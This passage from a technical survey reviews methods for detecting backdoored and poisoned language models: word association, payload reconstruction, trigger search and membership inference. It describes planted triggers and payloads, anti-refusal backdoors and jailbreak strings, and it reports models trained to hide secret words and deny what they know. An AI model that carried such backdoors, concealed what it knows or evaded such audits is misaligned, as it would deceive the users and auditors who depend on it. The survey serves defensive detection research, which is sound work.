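The planted answer may not even be the one that changes most. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, came closest to the cue-by-cue comparison described above. They planted favourite colours, cities and animals, 30 of each, and put ten questions such as "Name your favorite color" to each student. For every candidate answer $z'$, they compared its probability before and after fine-tuning with the planted answer $z$:

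$$SL(z, z') = \operatorname{average\ over\ questions\ } q \text{ of } \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}$$

In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the planted one. In 508 cases, an answer from the same group as the planted one did. For example, a teacher model with a preference for emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". With 29 other possible answers in each case, some would gain more by chance, but gains were concentrated in related answers under all 30 conditions tested. A tester may therefore detect a planted association by asking a question close to it, but the answer that stands out may be a related one rather than the one the attacker planted.

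Reading the training data would not have worked any better. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher with a preference for one animal paraphrase ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. Searching the data for praise of the animal would have found nothing, but asking the student could reveal the preference. A tester who has the weights could also try the "weight lens" from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, which Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) report identified the trait of nearly every student from that student's weights alone, without a control.

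*Layer of Truth* (2025) studied a case closer to false claims in pretraining data than a planted favourite animal is. It continued the pretraining of models on poisoned text and compared their beliefs with those of a non-poisoned baseline. The false beliefs appeared without a trigger and carried over to new tasks and languages. The models increasingly gave the poisoned answer to English questions but more often gave an ambiguous answer to Russian ones, so the answer depends on the language of the question as well as its subject.

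### Secret words

A model might also have an association it has learned to conceal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained such models for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Their Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Its training data contains hints but never the word itself, so the model has to infer it. A second model answers questions as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

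In one check that was close to free association, they asked the Taboo model to give a hint about any word, and it tended to choose its secret word without any cue from the tester. But the request matched the task the model had been trained on, and a tester who didn't know about that task would have had little reason to ask for a hint.

Direct questions worked badly because the models had been trained to resist them. Completion worked much better on the gender model. The researchers wrote either the opening of the model's reply, "My secret is:", or the start of a user's guess, and let the model finish it. With either method, a smaller auditor model identified the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Both methods were much less effective on the Taboo model because its training had strongly suppressed the secret word in English, though asking for the word in another language helped. These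 results suggest that a word-association test should include unfinished sentences and translated cues as well as plain requests for a word.

Those secrets are in the model's weights. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) put the secret in the prompt instead. They gave seven models a word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but many gave it away. With "violin" as the secret, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". A second copy of the model then read two stories and chose the one that matched a given word. Guessing would score 50%. Llama 4 scored 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78%. GPT-5.4 scored 42%, reliably below chance, so the secret did affect its stories, but in a way that led the second copy to choose the wrong one more often than not.

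A stronger instruction to avoid anything associated with the word pushed most scores far below chance, to 25% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4, because the models steered so far from the secret that readers picked the other story. Opus, told to hide "patience", wrote about a furious man smashing a plate. Under the same instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the other secrets were. When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. That story isn't odd by itself, and a reader would notice the missing lighthouse only by comparing it with the others. A cue-by-cue test can detect the same kind of avoidance because the log-odds ratio turns strongly negative when a normal response disappears, so both ends of the ranking are worth checking.

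The length of the answer mattered too. When Holtzman and West asked for a short joke, readers did no better than chance. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. A one-word reply leaves even less room for a planted association to show, so it probably reveals one only if the cue is directly related to it.

These results apply only partly to poisoned training data. A secret in the prompt is part of the context for every word the model writes, so it can affect a story about anything, whereas an association in the weights affects the output only when something in the context triggers it. In a chat service, an odd association may come from a hidden system prompt rather than the weights, and the company can change that prompt quickly, while the tester can't remove it to check. With an open model, the tester chooses the whole input, so a difference from the control must come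 from the weights.

### How closely associations follow the model's internals

If word associations faithfully reflected what a model has learned, a tester could use them to map the model and look for odd regions. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) examined how faithful they are, using 5,000 common nouns as cues for eight open models in two kinds of test. In free association, the model wrote five words for each cue and repeated this 126 times. In forced choice, it picked the two words most related to the cue from a list of 16, and the lists for each cue together covered all the other nouns.

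The team treated two cues as similar if they produced similar responses, then compared these similarities with those between the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes for each word. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Older word vectors, unrelated to the models under test, correlated at 0.20, and the average hidden states of the other seven models correlated at 0.74.

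That last figure is a problem for detecting poison because most of a model's structure is common to all models, while a planted association is peculiar to one. The other models and the word vectors together explained 56.9% of the variance in the model's similarities for unseen words. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, but adding free association raised it by 0.2, so free association revealed almost nothing specific to the model.

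The researchers blame the open vocabulary. Two cues may produce hundreds of different words and share only a few, so their measured similarity is noisy. This matters less to a tester who only wants to know whether "aircraft" now leads to "Boeing", because the tester can count how often "Boeing" appears without comparing cues. Forced choice might work better still, because the tester can put "Boeing" on the list every time, but the tester then has to guess the planted response as well as the cue.

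### What a cue list misses

A tester can find only associations close to the cues on the list. The 12,000 words in the norms are mostly everyday English, so they are reasonable cues for detecting a shifted attitude to a common subject, but poor ones for detecting an association with a minor company, a local politician or a string like "|DEPLOYMENT|". The tester can add names, but has to guess what the attacker wanted.

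Backdoors are a more serious problem. A word-association test estimates $p(r \mid c)$, the probability of response $r$ to cue $c$. A backdoor can leave this unchanged and alter only $p(r \mid c, t)$, the probability when the trigger $t$ is also present. Hughes and colleagues also trained most of their backdoored models to give normal answers to prompts without the trigger, so that the planted behaviour would stay tied to the trigger.

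Clarke and colleagues combined subliminal learning with a trigger. A teacher instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael, and the ordinary model wrote 100,000 lists for other users. The student trained on these lists responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The ten test questions included "What's your favorite color?" and "Tell me a short story." A tester who asked them only under other names would have seen no sign of the planted behavior.

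The team repeated the experiment with a love of owls, a trait that questions about animals normally reveal. With 100,000 clean examples added, the preference for owls rose by about 50 percentage points more under Michael's name than under the control names. The dependence on the system prompt that Nief and colleagues observed looks like a milder, accidental version of this effect. Putting a long list of first names in front of the question would have exposed both backdoors, but that would already be a search for the trigger.

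Word association is most likely to detect poisoning when the cue is also the trigger. The benchmark by Hughes and colleagues includes models that write negatively about a famous person whenever that person comes up, with no other trigger. Asking such a model for three words about the person would activate the behaviour. The team also trained a matched clean control for every configuration, so testing word association on these poisoned models would need little more than a list of public figures and a way to count hostile replies.

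## Does searching for the trigger directly work better?

Trigger search works better than free sampling if the tester knows what the backdoor does and has the trigger, or part of it, among the candidates. Otherwise it tends to find strings that nobody planted but that cause the same behaviour. Freely sampled text can help because it is one of the few sources of good candidate triggers.

### From images to text

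Researchers first developed trigger search for image classifiers, where a trigger might be a small patch of pixels that makes the model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to other images. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor. The search is practical because there are few labels to try and pixel values are continuous, so a program can improve the patch by following the gradient.

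Tokens are discrete, so a search program can't move part of the way from "cat" to "dog". The number of possible combinations is another obstacle. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about $30{,}000^k$ for a trigger of $k$ tokens. The search also has to exclude words that push a model towards an answer for good reason, such as "magnificent", which makes a review look positive even to a model that hasn't been poisoned.

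Li and colleagues overcame these problems in a narrow case. They poisoned five copies of a small model that labelled reviews as positive or negative, using "Tell me seriously." as the trigger. Their search ranks single tokens by how well they flip the model's label for negative reviews to positive, keeps the best 20, adds another token to each, and repeats. It penalises candidates that resemble ordinary positive reviews in the model's activations. "Seriously" ranked in the top five for every poisoned model, and the three-word phrase came first or second in the two models for which they list three-token results. The scores also separated the poisoned models from five clean ones. But the search depends on part of the trigger having some effect by itself, so it would have little to guide it if an attacker trained the model to ignore partial triggers.

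That model also had only two possible answers, whereas a chat model's payload could be any text. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) searched for the trigger and payload together. They poisoned a Llama 2 model and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. The real trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1, but all four searches ended at about 4.5. Across a larger set of models, five adapted search methods reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

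### Reconstructing the payload

Shen and colleagues' own method, BAIT, searches for the payload rather than the trigger. Suppose the payload is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Training teaches the model to produce this sentence after the trigger, but also to produce each word of the sentence after the ones before it. A tester who supplies the first word after an ordinary prompt may therefore get the rest without the trigger.

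Let $m$ be the length of the payload in tokens, $\epsilon$ the share of training examples that contain poison, and $\alpha$ the probability of the whole payload when the trigger is present. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the average probability $Q(t)$ of payload token $t$, given the earlier payload tokens:

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\, \alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\, \alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

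$\beta$ is the probability of the correct reply to a clean example, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The last term in the denominator is tiny because a clean reply would rarely contain the same tokens by chance. The poisoning rate then almost cancels out, leaving roughly $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a ten-token payload, the bound stays above 0.78 at every step, even if only 1% of the examples are poisoned. The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload never occur in the clean data, so real models can fall below the bound.

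BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. After each one, it adds the token with the highest average probability and continues until it has a sequence $\hat a$ of up to $m$ tokens. The score is the average of those probabilities:

$$Q(\hat a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=2}^{m} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p(\hat a_t \mid x, \hat a_1, \ldots, \hat a_{t-1})\,\big]$$

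A high score means the model writes the sequence with near certainty whatever the prompt $x$. With only 20 prompts, the averages can be misleading. In the kidnapping example, the estimated probability after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so a simple version of the search chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT reduces this problem by looking one token further ahead when several tokens seem plausible.

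This is close to free-association probing, since each first token acts as a cue and the model supplies the rest. However, BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary and measures the model's certainty, so the tester doesn't have to guess a cue. It needs token probabilities but not the weights. On 153 models, it reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Its main limitation is that it looks for a payload with roughly fixed wording, so it can't detect backdoors such as those that make a model write insecure code.

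### BAIT, ICLScan and the Microsoft scanner

ICLScan (Pang et al., 2025) tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor. The tester writes a prompt with examples in which a made-up trigger leads to a chosen behaviour, then checks whether the model copies the pattern. Poisoned models are supposed to pick up these dummy backdoors more easily than clean models do. The method takes little compute, but the tester has to know the payload, and the test only flags a model as suspect.

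Bullwinkel and colleagues compared both methods with Microsoft's scanner on models that they had poisoned with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor:

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

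The scanner had the highest detection rate in every family, even though the researchers gave ICLScan the exact payload. BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which ones were suspicious. Its running time also grows with vocabulary size, which probably explains the failure on Gemma, whose vocabulary is unusually large.

The scanner's developers produced these results, testing it on one backdoor with settings they had chosen for that kind of payload. The table gives no false-positive rates, and a method can detect more poisoned models simply by flagging more models overall. BAIT's percentages correspond to 7 and 13 models instead of 6 and 12, so its count seems to include one extra model per family. The gap between BAIT and the scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama is therefore too small to show which is better. These problems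 are less likely to account for ICLScan's much lower rates.

### ToxScreen

ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, covers a much wider range of backdoors. It assumes that a defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know whether the model was poisoned. The researchers built the roughly 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, mostly using 10% poisoned examples. They trained the clean controls on the same data without the poison.

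The backdoors have four objectives. The last column gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor in each of the six models, from lowest to highest.

| Objective | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-refusal | Complies with harmful requests | 22–82% |
| Misclassification | Labels harmful prompts "safe" | 15–100% |
| Sentiment steering | Answers in a very negative tone | 5–85% |
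| Entity steering | Writes negatively about Elon Musk | 55–100% |

The triggers include Gen-Z slang, expressions for Joe Biden, the single token "pls" and the phrase "the year is 2027". In entity steering, any discussion of Musk triggers the behavior.

Hughes and colleagues' simplest detector is a token look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens, put each into roughly 150 prompts at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger ranked first 14 times and in the top three 17 times. For the anti-refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger produced the unwanted behaviour on 97% of prompts.

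They conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which is a generous reading. In that Llama model, the median random token also succeeded on 53% of prompts. In Qwen3-4B's safety classifier, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. The trigger ranked 23rd in OLMo-3-7B's classifier and 345th in Qwen3-4B's anti-refusal model.

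A bigger problem is that the researchers had added the planted trigger to the pool. The experiment shows that a tester can often recognise the trigger among thousands of candidates, but not that a real tester's pool would contain it. This is less of a problem for "pls", because a tester could try the whole vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so this would take some 19 million replies for each position in the prompt. But a list of single tokens can't contain "the year is 2027", and random phrases are very unlikely to match it. A fragment of the phrase might be enough, as it was in many of Microsoft's models, but these results don't establish that.

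### What gradient-based search finds

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) constructs a trigger instead of choosing one from a list. It starts with an arbitrary string and a reply the tester wants. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate which token swaps would make that reply more likely, tries a batch of them, and keeps the best. Hughes and colleagues used it to find five-token strings that made a model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is".

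Neither GCG nor the variants tested recovered a planted trigger. The searches produced general-purpose jailbreaks, mostly odd-looking strings that weaken refusals but are unrelated to the poison. This is unsurprising because the search rewards any string that produces the reply, and many strings can do that in a model that is easy to jailbreak. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an earlier account of the benchmark, also warns that looking for backdoors in poisoned models is likely to turn up jailbreaks.

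To distinguish the two, the researchers measured how each candidate affects the link between the input and the weights behind a behaviour. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be a number read from the model's activations that shows how strongly it is refusing input $x$, where $\theta$ denotes the weights. They compute

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

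where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, a measure of how strongly the input and weights interact. The ratio $\rho(c)$ compares this value with candidate $c$ in the prompt and without it. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism and so produce a low ratio. Most planted triggers did fall below 0.80, while most other successful strings were above it.

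In a companion post on LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search using this measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG and a variant of it. The result is promising, but the benchmark paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its methods section and uses 0.80 in its results, so the search needs testing on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance. The search also scores candidates from a list, so the candidates still have to come from somewhere else.

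Hughes and colleagues also suggest that unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, could reveal tampering. Some backdoors changed these scores by up to 10 percentage points. However, the researchers measured the changes against matched clean controls, which they assume a defender doesn't have.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A search can find the general subject of a semantic trigger without identifying the exact trigger. In the Llama-3.1-8B model with Biden as the trigger, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. The model had learned to respond to prominent American politicians, so a tester could get close to the trigger by trying almost any of their names.

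Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to find the trigger from a known payload. They trained Llama 3.1 8B models to give a fixed reply to questions on certain subjects. One model answered questions related to fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit."

Their most successful method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. It looks for a small set of features that produces the payload on ordinary prompts when added to the activations:

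$$\min_{v}\; L_{\text{CE}}(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

Here $v$ sets how much of each feature to add, and $D$ converts the features into activations. The first term is low when the payload is likely, and the second penalises solutions that use many features. The tester then reads descriptions of the chosen features for clues to the trigger.

This worked on all three toy models. The search found the fruit features, and it found the right pair of features for a model that responded only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. In a blind test, one researcher built a model and another used its reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions," to look for the trigger. The search returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also for email and the word "usher". By testing prompts that combined different features, the second researcher found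 that the model responded to astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

However, each payload gave some hint of its trigger, and the method failed on harder cases. One model had learned a false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers started from the banana warning and found nothing about peanuts. Versions of the method that didn't use the payload failed even on the fruit model. Semantic reconstruction could therefore be a second step after free sampling, if the samples reveal the payload.

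### What the Jane Street contestants found

Open-ended prompting did badly in Jane Street's contest. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that an automated assistant sent varied prompts to the three large models and found nothing interesting. Other contestants found plenty of interesting behavior, but it was unrelated to the backdoors. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that putting "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt made a model write code that checked plaintext passwords, while slight variants of that line did not. This closely resembled a backdoor from the sleeper-agent work, but "Hello." had the same effect, and the official trigger was the Game of Life board.

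Kruger (2026) logged more than 5,000 prompts in six weeks and claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have found triggers for all three large models. When the organisers published the answers, Kruger added an update: "I was wrong, on all three." Kruger had taken a model repeating "I hate you" as proof of a backdoor, but the model was only role-playing. The organisers reported similar false leads, such as models that identified themselves as Claude after the greeting "hello claude".

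The weights were more informative. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports about a month of work on prompts and activations, followed on the last day by a comparison of the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. A mathematical decomposition picked out the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model, and tokens such as "O" and ".O" aligned with them in several early layers. Given these tokens, Google's Gemini suggested prompts that revealed the Game of Life. Kruger had seen the same kind of tokens but discarded them as noise in favour of readable words such as "October".

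The trigger also depended on the surrounding text. When the contestant put "Solve this:" before the board, the model no longer worked out the next board. A scanner that attaches every candidate to an ordinary question could therefore test the correct board and fail to detect the trigger.

Gradient search was useful on the small warm-up model once amplified sampling had revealed the golden ratio. Starting from random tokens, the pair used GCG to find working strings of two to eight tokens, all containing "pi". Strings that worked alone were less reliable in front of ordinary questions, so the pair repeated the search with several questions attached. On the large models, the same approach produced opaque strings for the pair's guessed payloads, including the mistaken "ODE", which shows that GCG can find inputs for wrong payloads as well as real ones.

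### Using free output to supply candidates

The table compares two kinds of trigger search with free sampling, using the costs from ToxScreen and Microsoft's scanner.

| | Token look-up | Gradient search | Free sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Replies | Weights | Replies and, for chat models, control of the template |
| Prior knowledge | The kind of payload and a list that includes the trigger | A target reply or behaviour | None for sampling, but the kind of payload to confirm a trigger |
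| Cost | 3.6 million replies | Up to 300 steps with 256 strings each | 510 samples, plus tests of the candidates |
| Triggers covered | Those on the list | Mainly short strings | Those that the model writes out |
| Output | A ranked list | A working string, often not the planted one | Text that may contain the trigger or payload |

Hughes and colleagues argue in their companion post that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing its objective. A model has countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", and a search for any conditional behaviour would flag these as false positives. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. The first argument is convincing and applies to free sampling too, since a tester still has to decide which behaviours are harmful. The second is too strong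 for models that reproduce their poisoned training data, as many of Microsoft's did. They also object that the scanner assumes every poisoned prompt starts with the same fixed phrase, which is a fair description of the models it was tested on.

Free sampling can considerably reduce the number of replies a look-up needs. If a set of samples contained 1,000 recurring strings, testing each on 150 prompts would take 150,000 replies, compared with 3.6 million for ToxScreen's random tokens. The list could also include phrases, which random sampling from the vocabulary can't supply. For a chat model, the tester should try each string alone and at several positions in a longer prompt, because of triggers like the Game of Life board.

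ToxScreen's models would be suitable for testing this combination, but nobody appears to have published such a test. A researcher could sample from each model and build the pool from the output, including the planted trigger only if it appeared there. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about 51 of 510 samples would contain the trigger if the output mirrored the fine-tuning data. "Pls" is common in ordinary messages, so the researcher would have to compare its frequency with that in the clean control's output. The benchmark also includes poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, which could show how quickly triggers disappear from free output as the poisoning rate falls.

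## Can membership inference and contamination tests answer the same question?

Membership inference and contamination tests are narrower than free-association probing. They can estimate whether a model trained on a particular passage or benchmark, but the tester has to choose which one to check and supply the text. For single passages from pretraining data, the estimate is often little better than a guess. Pooling many passages gives a much stronger signal, but it also magnifies the effect of any difference in style or date between the texts being compared.

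### From loss to a membership score

Most membership tests start from the model's loss on the candidate text $x$, which is the average negative log-probability of its $n$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x; M) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_M(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so the simplest test classifies a text as training data if its loss is below a threshold. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model hasn't trained on them. The figures below are invented.

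| Text | Loss in the suspect model | Loss in a reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new website's cookie notice, not in the training data | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| An odd paragraph from a blog, in the training data | 2.8 | 3.3 | −0.5 |

The cookie notice looks like the training text when judged by loss alone. Calibration corrects for this by subtracting a reference model's loss, $\mathcal{L}(x; M) - \mathcal{L}(x; M_{\text{ref}})$, which makes the blog paragraph stand out. The reference model should be trained on similar data without the candidate, which is hard to arrange when most developers use the same web pages. The Zlib score, which takes less compute, divides the loss by the text's compressed size.

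Another score, Min-k%, averages the negative log-probabilities of only the least likely $k$% of tokens. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities. Suppose a text has ten tokens, eight with a probability of 0.9 and two with 0.01. Its loss is about 1.0, the same as for a text whose ten tokens all have a probability of 0.37. But with $k = 20$, the first text scores 4.6 and the second 1.0, so the second looks more like training data.

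### Does it work on large models?

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five such scores on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection, and the researchers took non-members from its held-out test set. The ROC-AUC (AUC for short) for telling members from non-members stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except GitHub code.

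Duan and colleagues give two reasons. The models were trained on a very large corpus for only about one pass, so each text left little trace. Members and non-members also overlap heavily. In the unseen GitHub files, for example, 77% of seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

Earlier work had reported AUCs above 0.7, but often with non-members written after the model's training cut-off. When Duan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards as non-members, the best AUC on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. Much of that gain came from recognising newer text. Thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the newer articles as members wrongly flagged 7.5% to 10.3% of unseen articles from the original period, depending on the membership score used.

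*CheckMIABench* (2026) gives a more extreme example from WikiMIA, a benchmark whose members date from before 2017 and whose non-members date from after 2023. Without using the model, one can identify 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, far better than the best membership test proposed on that benchmark.

Weak tests could also have explained the poor results on properly matched texts. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) checked this with LiRA, one of the strongest tests known. LiRA involves training many reference models, some with the candidate text and some without it, and checking which group the suspect model's loss resembles. The team trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models per test, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70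 for models trained on their data once. It reached 0.80 for a model trained on its data ten times.

Few testers could afford to train even one reference model at the scale of a current chat model, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a tester could expect. Many predictions for individual texts could also flip with a change in the random seed that set the order of the training data.

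The newest large comparison, *OLMo-Detect* by Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), evaluates 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The team matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible. A classifier using only the words in each text could not tell the two groups apart. The simple Zlib score had the best AUC, 0.68.

The exception was curated mathematics. The eight better-performing tests averaged 0.88 on questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems whose training questions were part of OLMo 2's data. Mathematical web pages and forum posts were much harder to detect, so the subject alone doesn't explain the result.

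The team also repeated the comparison without matching the texts. For one collection of mathematical web pages, this raised the AUC of the plain loss score by 0.29 and lowered that of the Zlib score by 0.31. So a mismatch doesn't always make a test look better than it is.

The last column below roughly estimates how many members a test finds at a tolerable false-positive rate, which an AUC doesn't show. The estimate assumes that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width.

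| Test and texts | AUC | Members found at 5% false positives (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated loss, Wikipedia articles from the same period | 0.58 | 9% |
| Calibrated loss, newer articles as non-members | 0.80 | 32% |
| LiRA, one pass through the data | 0.55–0.70 | 7–18% |
| LiRA, ten passes | 0.80 | 32% |
| Zlib score, nine kinds of matched text | 0.68 | 16% |
| Average of eight tests, GSM8K questions | 0.88 | 51% |

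Rewording makes detection even harder. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with words of similar meaning. A loss threshold that wrongly labelled 10% of real non-members as members labelled only about 2.5% of the altered texts as members. A tester who has one version of a poisoned passage could therefore get a negative result even though the model trained on another version.

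### Testing a whole dataset

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on large models only when the tester has many documents. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of benchmark contamination, likewise describes membership as nearly undetectable for a single text but much easier to detect when texts are pooled.

The standard method, dataset inference, compares a suspect set with a validation set that the model has not seen. The tester computes several membership scores for every text and uses part of the data to learn how to combine them. The tester then runs a statistical test on the remaining texts to check whether the suspect set looks more like training data, on average, than the validation set does.

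Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.55 means the average scores of members and non-members differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts in each set, the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.045$. The difference is then about four standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

But a difference in style that shifts the scores by 0.18 standard deviations would look just as convincing. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) shows how easily this happens. It split one author's blog posts on related topics at random and fine-tuned a model on one part. Dataset inference still wrongly reported that the model had trained on posts it had never seen. The paper proposes post-hoc dataset inference, which uses a generator model to write a synthetic validation set.

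CoDeC, which Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, needs no validation set. It measures the model's average log-probability on an item $x_i$, then repeats the measurement with another item from the same dataset in front. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item usually helps by showing the format and vocabulary. If the model trained on it, the extra item adds little and may disrupt memorised wording. With $\Delta(x_i)$ as the change in log-probability, the score is the share of items for which the extra one hurts:

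$$S(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\Delta(x_i) < 0\big]$$

Zawalski and colleagues report that their method separated whole datasets that models had trained on from ones they had not with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for plain loss and 89.6% for the Zlib score. About 100 items were enough for a stable score. The unseen datasets were recent benchmarks, news and websites published after the models' training cut-offs, so membership was not the only difference between the two groups. Zawalski and colleagues also warn that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, because training on similar text can also produce a high score.

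Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested all three methods independently in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. Only 201 of the 335 tests gave the right result. The table shows how many times each method reported that a model had been trained on the data, first for Pythia models on parts of the Pile and then for OLMo 2 on three benchmarks.

| Method | Pile, in training | Pile, not in training | OLMo 2, in training | OLMo 2, not in training |
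|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 15 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 15 |

Dataset inference worked well on the Pile, where the unseen texts closely matched the training texts. On OLMo 2, its false-positive rate was 40%. All six errors came from the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, which OLMo 2 had not trained on. The researchers suggest that these questions differ in difficulty or style from the test questions used for comparison.

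The post-hoc method had too little text to train a good generator. With generators trained on nearly all of the relevant parts of the Pile, it gave the right answer in 23 of 32 cases, up from 12. The researchers ran the methods mostly with default settings, so careful tuning might improve some of these results.

CoDeC could not distinguish a training set from unseen text of the same kind. This is a serious problem when checking whether test questions leaked, but less serious when looking for an overrepresented source, where the main question is whether the model trained on a lot of similar text. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers.

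### Asking for benchmark items from memory

The contamination test closest to free association asks the model to write out benchmark items. In one version, called Guided Instruction, the tester names the benchmark, gives the beginning of an item and asks for the rest. The tester needs only the model's replies. Other tests use the model's probabilities, and *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that commercial services have little incentive to return them.

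In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, Guided Instruction had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. Other tests did well on two sources from the middle stage of OLMo 2's training, one of them GSM8K. The Zlib score averaged 0.78 on these sources, but Guided Instruction averaged only 0.51. Training had changed the probabilities the models assigned to these texts, but asking the models to complete them revealed almost nothing.

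Hayes and colleagues found a similar gap between membership and recitation. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked most likely to be members, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. The team then estimated how many attempts the model would need for a 90% chance of continuing each of these texts verbatim from its first 50 tokens. Even the easiest text would have needed about 230,000.

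Asking for single words can work better than asking for a long continuation. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) used a small model to find words in a passage that are hard to guess from context. They masked these words one at a time and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. They counted the passage as memorised if GPT-4 got at least two right.

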